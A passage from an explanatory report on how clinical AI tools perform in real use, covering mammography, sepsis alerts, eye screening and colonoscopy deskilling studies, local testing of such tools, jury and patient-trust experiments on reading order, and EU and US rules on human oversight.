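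The researchers learned of this from feedback sessions during the study and changed their analysis. They estimated e, the probability that a scan would end up in the AI group given which radiologists read it and whether it had the normal tag. They then weighted each scan as follows:

- scans in the AI group: 1 − e
- scans in the control group: e

Suppose one pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 95 of every 100 tagged scans. Those 95 scans count for 0.05 each and the 5 read without the viewer count for 0.95 each, so each group has a total weight of 4.75. A pair that uses the viewer for half of its scans contributes 25 to each group. This weighting balances the groups, but the result mostly describes radiologists who often read scans both with and without the viewer.

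The adjustment changed the results substantially. In the raw data, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group 38.4, so AI seemed to raise recalls by 16%. After adjustment, AI seemed to lower recalls by 2.5%, and the gain in detection rose from about 8% to 17.6%.

Eisemann and colleagues checked the method with simulations and with a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percent remains possible. The adjustment also uses only the normal tag, not what the radiologist saw. If a radiologist noticed something odd and switched viewers before reporting it, a likely recall moved to the control group, which would make the AI group's recall rate look too low. Such switches would also move cancers to the control group, so they cannot explain the higher detection rate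 with AI.

PRAIM is good evidence that this package can work in ordinary screening, though Vara employees co-wrote the paper. It does not show that delaying the alert was better than displaying it from the start, because no group saw the same alerts early.

### Sepsis alerts and the problem of prompt responders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use software that monitors patient records for early signs of it. The software can fail because it misses patients, clinicians dismiss its alerts, or the alerts arrive too late.

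The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used example of such software. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent evaluation found that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%) and that only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis (positive predictive value 12%). With so many false alerts, ignoring one is an understandable habit and usually the right decision for the individual patient.

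Clinicians responded more often to another system, TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, but for only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. After feedback from clinicians, TREWS began waiting at one hospital for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but the patient is sicker by the time the alert arrives.

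When clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not address it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents this as evidence that the alert can improve outcomes. But patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may also have been easier to treat. The invented figures below show how this could produce a similar gap even if responding quickly had no effect on survival.

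| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of sepsis (10% die) | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Unclear signs (20% die) | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All patients | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the first column only because clinicians confirmed the clear cases sooner. Better-staffed wards may also answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways. A patient who dies two hours after an unanswered alert can never be counted in the prompt-response group. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors such as age and blood pressure, but the reason a clinician was slow to respond is often not recorded.

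Comparing patients with and without an alert system avoids part of this problem. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with such systems (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This association doesn't establish that the alerts reduced deaths, because hospitals often improve other parts of sepsis care when they introduce an alert.

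Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured what happened after deployment. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under usual care. This is firmer evidence that an alert changed treatment, but faster antibiotics do not guarantee fewer deaths.

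### Eye screening in Thailand and the search for saved time

In an early field test of AI eye screening, Google researchers watched nurses in Thai clinics use a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They reported in 2020 that the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Some nurses had no properly darkened room for taking photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

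A later Thai study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues included 7,651 patients. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a 2024 review by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, lists the software's sensitivity in that study as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%. These figures are excellent, but they don't show how many photographs the software can't grade. If a clinic referred one patient in five because the software couldn't grade their photographs, it would refer 200 per 1,000. False alarms at that specificity would add fewer than 50.

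Wenderott and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of imaging AI in real clinical settings to see whether the software made work more efficient. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. But when they combined the comparable studies, they found no significant effect on the time to read CT scans, perform colonoscopies or report on flagged head scans.

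The head-scan result combined three hospital studies of the same company's bleed-detection software. In the United States, the average time to report a flagged scan fell from about 64 minutes to 53. In Switzerland it rose from 60 to 63, and in Australia from 67 to 80. The Australian radiologists consulted the software after their normal reading, while the other two sites used it to reorder the queue.

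The length of the existing queue matters too. In a US study by Ginat, flagged outpatient scans waited 70 minutes instead of more than 11 hours. Flagged emergency scans waited 72 minutes instead of 85, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists already read emergency scans quickly, so the software could save little time.

Most of the evidence is also of poor quality. Wenderott and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious or critical in 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies, and high in all three randomised ones. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest. Only three estimated how much work the AI saved, and none measured mental workload. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reports that 22 of 31 studies found better efficiency. Given these weaknesses, such a count can make the evidence look stronger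 than it is.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

AI can also affect how well clinicians work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. As Sánchez reports, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

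This could be a loss of skill, but Sánchez mentions other possible explanations, such as seasonal variation, changes over time and differences between patients. Once AI is available, the patients examined without it may also be a different group, for example if endoscopists prefer to use it on patients likely to have polyps.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

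| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. The adjusted Polish odds ratio was 0.69, which lies outside that interval. The Norwegian results are therefore hard to reconcile with a skill loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different kinds of polyps.

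The endoscopists in the Norwegian study also had limited exposure to AI, often about 100 colonoscopies each, and knew that researchers were recording their results. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. It remains possible that skills decline after years of daily use, or that trainees who have always had AI never fully develop them.

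### What changes outside the laboratory

Prevalence is the easiest difference to calculate. Suppose software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and clinicians use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Half the patients have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 450 | 9 |
| False flags | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 8.3% |
| Patients with the disease and no flag | 50 | 1 |

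A radiologist who accepts every flag would be right nine times out of ten in the first group but wrong eleven times out of twelve in the second. The second group is close to breast screening, where *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that between 0.64% and 1.22% of women in the datasets had cancer. In the two CAD reader studies, 26% and 30% of cases had cancer. Those studies could still measure whether CAD helped radiologists recognise a cancer, but they gave them little experience of the long runs of false marks that followed in practice.

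Time pressure and interruptions change how carefully clinicians consider each alert. Participants in an experiment can finish one case before starting the next, but an on-call radiologist may record a provisional reading, answer the phone and return to an alert about a scan they no longer remember clearly. A delay of a few seconds can also matter. Clinical officers at Penda Health in Kenya couldn't use feedback that arrived after they had moved on.

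People may be more careful when their decisions have real consequences. In a 2008 study of this "laboratory effect", David Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Agarwal and colleagues found no such gap in their chest X-ray experiment. Experiments may therefore sometimes understate how well clinicians perform in practice. Neither study tested whether the effect of AI differs between the two settings.

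Finally, clinicians and software both change after deployment. Clinicians may learn to ignore a type of false alarm, or stop checking outputs after a long run of correct ones. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data come from an early stage, when radiologists were still learning to use the system. Vara also updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times during the study, so the published result averages several versions.

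### Testing a system locally

Because results depend so much on the setting, a hospital needs its own evidence before it relies on published results. It can start with a silent run, in which the software analyses every new case but clinicians never see the output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run at 12 sites, where Google's mammography system processed 9,266 cases without affecting care. The system worked technically, but its scores had shifted from those in earlier data, and the researchers concluded that its thresholds needed recalibration. If the sites had gone live with the old thresholds, the system would have flagged cases at a different rate than in the earlier tests.

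The flag rate is the quickest measure to check because it requires no reference standard. With 90% sensitivity and specificity and a prevalence of 1%, the software should flag 10.8% of cases. In a run of 2,000 cases, chance would rarely move this by more than about 1.4 percentage points, so a rate of 14% would be a clear warning. Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. If it is about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires about 140 patients with the disease. Finding that many would take about 14,000 mammograms at a prevalence of 1%, or about 1,200 head scans if 12% show a bleed. A silent run should also record how long the output takes to arrive and how many cases the software cannot process. Recording these would have exposed the trouble with the Thai photographs.

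The next step is a small pilot in which a few clinicians use the system with real patients and a colleague checks their decisions before they affect treatment. The pilot is meant to show how people use the system, so an observer can note when clinicians open the output, what they do when it is late and how they work around it. In PRAIM, a few days of observation might have revealed that radiologists were switching viewers, before the habit affected hundreds of thousands of readings. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical studies of this kind, covers safety, errors and how people used the system, as well as its accuracy.

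Clinicians also need training before the pilot. Pedersen and colleagues point to a recent curriculum from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy on the safe and effective use of AI. A hospital can add the results of its silent run to the training, so that clinicians know roughly what share of flags will be correct in their own department.

The hospital can then compare two workflows, such as an immediate flag and one that appears only when a radiologist clears a scan. It should assign scans or shifts at random, because leaving the choice to radiologists would recreate the selection problem in PRAIM. Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong would let the hospital apply the break-even rule. Storing the AI's original output would let it compare the assisted clinicians with the AI alone. A small hospital may not be able to detect a difference in missed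 disease, but it can still measure reading times, revisions and how often clinicians abandon a correct first answer.

Monitoring after launch should include overrides, misses and unaided skill. Although overrides are easy to count, their rate can be misread. At a prevalence of 1%, clinicians who judged every flag correctly would reject 92% of them, so a high override rate may be appropriate. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking. To tell which, the hospital needs specialists to review a random sample of both accepted and rejected flags.

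Misses are harder to find because nothing draws attention to them. As in a trial, the hospital can reread a random sample of cleared cases and search later records for missed diagnoses. Clinicians should also be able to report errors. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends that they report missed polyps and wrong classifications, and that reporting not add a significant burden. One button beside the AI's output would be more likely to work than a long form.

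Measuring unaided skill requires clinicians to do some work without AI, and the hospital should choose those sessions at random so that the patients are comparable. Detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for missed bleeds. One endoscopist would take far too long to do that many, so the hospital has to pool results across a department or with other hospitals. Measurement is easier in radiology, because radiologists can read a stored set of past scans without AI every year.

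Each software update can invalidate these results. The hospital should record the software version with every output, test each new version on stored local cases before installing it, and recheck the flag rate during the first weeks of use. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to switch off the software, and who has the authority to do so on a night shift.

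## What jurors, patients and regulators ask of a workflow

A hospital that has tested a workflow on its own patients may still have to defend it in court, explain it to patients and show that it complies with the law. Experiments have measured how lay people judge different workflows, and legislation limits how a hospital may use the software.

### The same missed bleed, read once or twice

In March 2026, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* on how jurors might judge a radiologist who overrules a correct AI. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The patient had a CT scan to rule out bleeding before treatment with t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the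 radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, clinician-first version, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the flag. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances", then said whether this radiologist had met that duty.

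After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The difference is 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the single-reading group was almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts above work out to 41%.

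In the double-reading version, the radiologist gave an opinion before seeing the flag, but also looked at the scan twice rather than once. Participants may have valued the independent opinion, or they may have taken the second look as a sign of care. Testing a version with two readings after the flag would separate these explanations. If the second look explains the result, a hospital could get the same benefit without hiding the flag.

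The benefit might also shrink if most hospitals had radiologists read scans twice. Participants judged the radiologist against what radiologists usually do, and reading a scan twice may have seemed better than usual. If it became standard, jurors might stop giving credit for it and judge a single reading more harshly.

### When jurors know how often the AI is wrong

The same group had used the brain-bleed case in an earlier experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that more than 1,300 people took part. They judged that case and another in which a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient later died. Some participants read a version without AI. The others read versions in which the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of them also learned the AI's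 error rates.

The table combines the results of both experiments for the brain-bleed case.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | about 33% |
| 2025: AI flagged the bleed | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI flagged it, radiologist read once | 74.7% |
| 2026: AI flagged it, radiologist read twice | 52.9% |

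A correct AI flag raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by almost 20 percentage points compared with no AI. Reading twice brought that share back to about the level without AI, although this comparison is between two separate experiments. More than half of the participants still sided with the patient.

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain a bleed. In the evaluation of 432 head scans in the first section, it was 1 of 342, or 0.3%. A radiologist who overruled a flag would instead want jurors to know the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, which was 39 of 90, or 43%, in the same evaluation. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with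 it. He suspects that people otherwise think AI is more accurate than it is. A hospital that has measured its AI's false discovery rate could therefore help its radiologists in court, if the judge admits the figure as evidence.

### What a vignette can say about a verdict

The participants decided alone, online and from a short vignette, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and then deliberate. The vignette also stated as fact that the missed bleed caused the injury, which the patient's lawyers would have to prove in court. The 53% therefore doesn't predict how often patients would win. The difference between the versions is more informative because both simplify a trial in the same ways, but expert testimony could still shrink or enlarge it.

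Researchers use vignettes partly because they have few verdicts to study. Most malpractice cases end in a settlement outside the public record, and those that go to court take years, according to Penn State. Jurors' views can still affect these settlements, because each side's lawyers estimate what a jury would decide.

These experiments also assume that the radiologist has already made a mistake, but a hospital's legal exposure depends on how many mistakes its radiologists make as well. If every missed bleed led to a claim and jurors responded as they did in 2026, the clinician-first workflow would lose its legal advantage only if radiologists using it missed at least 41% more of the bleeds that the AI had flagged. In the veterinary experiment, clinician-first readers missed, if anything, fewer real findings when the AI was right.

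According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses a bleed, and it could make matters worse. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations often led radiologists to abandon a correct first reading. If a radiologist writes "bleed" and then changes the report to "no bleed" after seeing that the AI has cleared the scan, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the first answer was right.

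### Fear of liability and wrong flags

Because radiologists can be penalized for overruling a correct AI flag, they have a reason to follow wrong ones too. Grayson Baird, who co-authored both jury experiments, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". When they follow a wrong flag, patients have unnecessary scans and worry about them, and everyone pays for the extra care.

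A simple calculation suggests how strong this incentive might be. Suppose a radiologist orders more tests when the probability of a bleed exceeds

F / (F + L),

where F is the cost to the radiologist of a false alarm and L is the cost of a miss. If L is 19 times F, the threshold is 5%. The 2025 experiment suggests that a correct flag makes jurors about a third more likely to side with the patient. If L rises by a third, the threshold falls to 3.8%. On these invented costs, fear of liability would change the decision only for scans with a probability between 3.8% and 5%. Radiologists who overestimate the legal risk would order many more tests.

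Most disagreements with the AI never reach a lawyer, because the AI is usually wrong. Lawsuits come from the few cases in which its flag was correct. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* evaluated 3,902 head scans from an emergency radiology department. The software flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, 16 of which a second radiologist found. In another 209 scans, at least one radiologist or one of the three products suspected a bleed that wasn't there. Even if some of those false alarms came from the radiologists, a radiologist who overrules a flag will usually be right.

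Surveys give mixed evidence on whether fear of being sued changes what radiologists do. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of a breast imaging society in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer could later find the flag. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, however, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who distrusts a flag may still order another scan for legal protection, and sceptical radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues followed wrong advice anyway.

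An older experiment is consistent with Baird's argument. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes how Tobia and colleagues tested potential jurors' views of AI advice on treatment. They concluded that the jury pool was surprisingly favourable to the use of AI. If jurors are lenient towards physicians who follow AI and harsh towards those who overrule it, both responses encourage physicians to agree with AI.

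### What patients think of the order

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations: screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from a retinal image, and a glaucoma check. The physician used either no AI, descriptive AI that highlighted features in the images, or diagnostic AI that also suggested a diagnosis. In every version, the physician made the final decision.

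In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the decision averaged 5.00 on a 7-point scale with diagnostic AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.28 without AI. People who read about diagnostic AI were also more likely to think the physician would neglect their individual circumstances. In written comments, some participants said they would prefer the physician to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

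The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that idea by varying the order as well as the type of AI.

| | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, concurrent | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, clinician-first | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, concurrent | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, clinician-first | 5.35 | 5.67 |

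In the concurrent workflow, participants trusted the decision 0.64 points less with diagnostic AI than with descriptive AI. When the physician judged first, the gap was 0.19 points and no longer statistically significant. Schaffernak and colleagues say that having the physician judge first eliminated the aversion to diagnostic AI, but their data are also compatible with a remaining gap of up to about 0.4 points. It would be safer to say that most of the aversion disappeared.

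Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust. The first experiment found no significant differences. In the second, people were less willing to follow advice from a physician who used diagnostic AI concurrently than from one who used descriptive AI, but not significantly less willing than when the physician used no AI. With diagnostic AI, the clinician-first order raised willingness by 0.29 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A hospital therefore can't assume that a workflow patients trust more will lead more of them to accept treatment.

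The vignettes may have hidden part of an effect on willingness. Every consultation ended with a worrying result that needed action, and people may accept treatment to be safe even if they dislike how the physician reached the decision. An all-clear might have produced larger differences. Schaffernak and colleagues also measured willingness with a single question, and many answers were already near the top of the scale.

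The participants were mostly students or employees studying part-time and averaged about 25 years old, much younger than typical glaucoma patients. They also knew more about the workflow than most patients do. In the clinician-first versions, the physician stated an opinion before consulting the AI, and one participant wrote that the AI's use was reassuring for this reason. Even so, 108 of the 850 people who began the second experiment failed the question about whether the physician had stated an opinion first, and the researchers excluded them. The pattern was similar when they included everyone who failed such questions. A patient who never meets the radiologist can't observe the order, so it could affect trust only if the hospital explained it.

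### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on keeping a human in the loop, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The required measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

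The article does not specify whether a clinician should see the AI's output before or after forming an opinion. A radiologist who sees a flag immediately can still override it, so a concurrent workflow seems compatible with the text. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. EU lawmakers did not require a similar procedure for medical AI.

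Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed them by a year because the technical standards were late. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the rules.

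Even after that date, much of the software already in hospitals may be exempt from the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that systems on the market before the deadline are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems used by public authorities are treated separately. The rules may also change. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes a provision that limits specific AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

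### FDA guidance and cleared uses

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026.

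Software that looks for bleeds on CT scans is a device whatever the workflow, because it analyses images. A program that works from written notes may qualify for the exemption if it explains its recommendations. Clinicians can "independently review" those reasons after reading the recommendation, so the exemption doesn't require them to judge the case first.

Reading order does appear in the uses for which the FDA clears individual devices:

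- **Second reader.** This is a clinician-first workflow, and was the intended use of early mammography CAD.
- **Concurrent reader.** The marks are available while the clinician reads. The FDA cleared Transpara, a mammography product, for this use in 2018.
- **Triage.** The software notifies a clinician that a scan may need urgent review. Under the FDA's regulation for such products, it may not mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the queue, and clinicians still read every scan as usual.

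The triage category doesn't guarantee an independent reading. When the software notifies a clinician of a suspected bleed, the workflow becomes effectively AI-first, even though the manufacturer has not claimed that the software helps with diagnosis. US rules can therefore specify the order in which the clinician and the AI read for a particular product, but they set no general order for clinical AI.

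### How far a hospital may depart from the cleared use

US law gives clinicians considerable freedom to use a device off-label, meaning in ways the FDA has not cleared. The FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and claim, but federal law generally stops it from interfering with how a practitioner uses a legally marketed device to care for a patient. A hospital could therefore ask radiologists to record a reading before opening a concurrent aid. It could also show a second-reader product's marks from the start, but the manufacturer's tests would not show how well that works. If a patient then sued, their lawyer could point to the departure from the instructions.

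European hospitals will have less freedom. Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow its instructions for use, but leaves them free to organise their own resources and activities. If the instructions don't specify the order of reading, the hospital can probably choose. If they specify second-reader use, showing the AI's marks before the clinician has finished reading unaided would conflict with them. For medical devices, this duty also begins in August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

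A clearance can also restrict which patients benefit. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* had to exclude X-rays taken from front to back because the software's clearance did not cover them. Radiographers often take X-rays this way when a patient is too ill to stand, so a hospital that follows the clearance has no AI second reader for some of its sickest patients.

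Selective automation is a much bigger change than altering the reading order. If a hospital uses triage software to clear scans that nobody then reads, the software is doing the radiologist's job, a use that the triage category expressly excludes.

### Where these demands conflict with the evidence

Jurors and potential patients both responded better to the clinician-first workflow, but it did not clearly improve overall accuracy in the experiments on order. It can also take much longer, as it did for the sleep scorers. Bernstein accepts that reading twice takes more time and thinks each practice has to weigh the extra time against its legal risk.

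Supporters of having clinicians read a case before seeing the AI's output can reply that if accuracy doesn't favour either order, a hospital may reasonably choose on other grounds. Schaffernak and colleagues argue that patients seem to value accuracy, accountability, transparency and personal contact above speed. A recorded first reading also shows what the clinician thought without the AI, which helps the hospital audit the workflow.

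A workflow can satisfy jurors and patients without making anyone safer. A patient whose bleed goes undetected has the same injury whether the radiologist looked once or twice. For the radiologists who read dog X-rays, the second look changed little. Patients who trust the clinician-first order also assume that forming an opinion first protects the physician from the AI's errors, but the specialists who used PULSE gave up many of their own answers.

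An alert that appears only when the software and the radiologist disagree could reduce the conflict about reading time. With the head-scan software from the first section, a radiologist whose first readings were all correct would need a second look at only 40 of the 432 scans. In any case like the one the jurors read, the radiologist would still have read the scan both before and after the flag. Radiologists in German breast screening accepted about half of such alerts, so the second look can be more than a formality. No experiment has tested whether jurors or patients would value this arrangement as much as a full double reading.

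Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on clinicians being aware of automation bias, but in one trial wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI, the law neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A hospital controls many of those conditions, including staffing, interruptions and the time allowed for each scan.

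A regulator could answer that it would be premature to fix whether clinicians assess a case before or after seeing the AI's output while the experiments disagree, and that a fixed order would be dangerous in emergencies such as sepsis, where a warning may need to reach the clinician at once. Under Article 14, a manufacturer can specify that a sepsis alert appears immediately and that a clinician reads a screening mammogram before seeing the AI's output. Article 26 would then require the hospital to follow those instructions.
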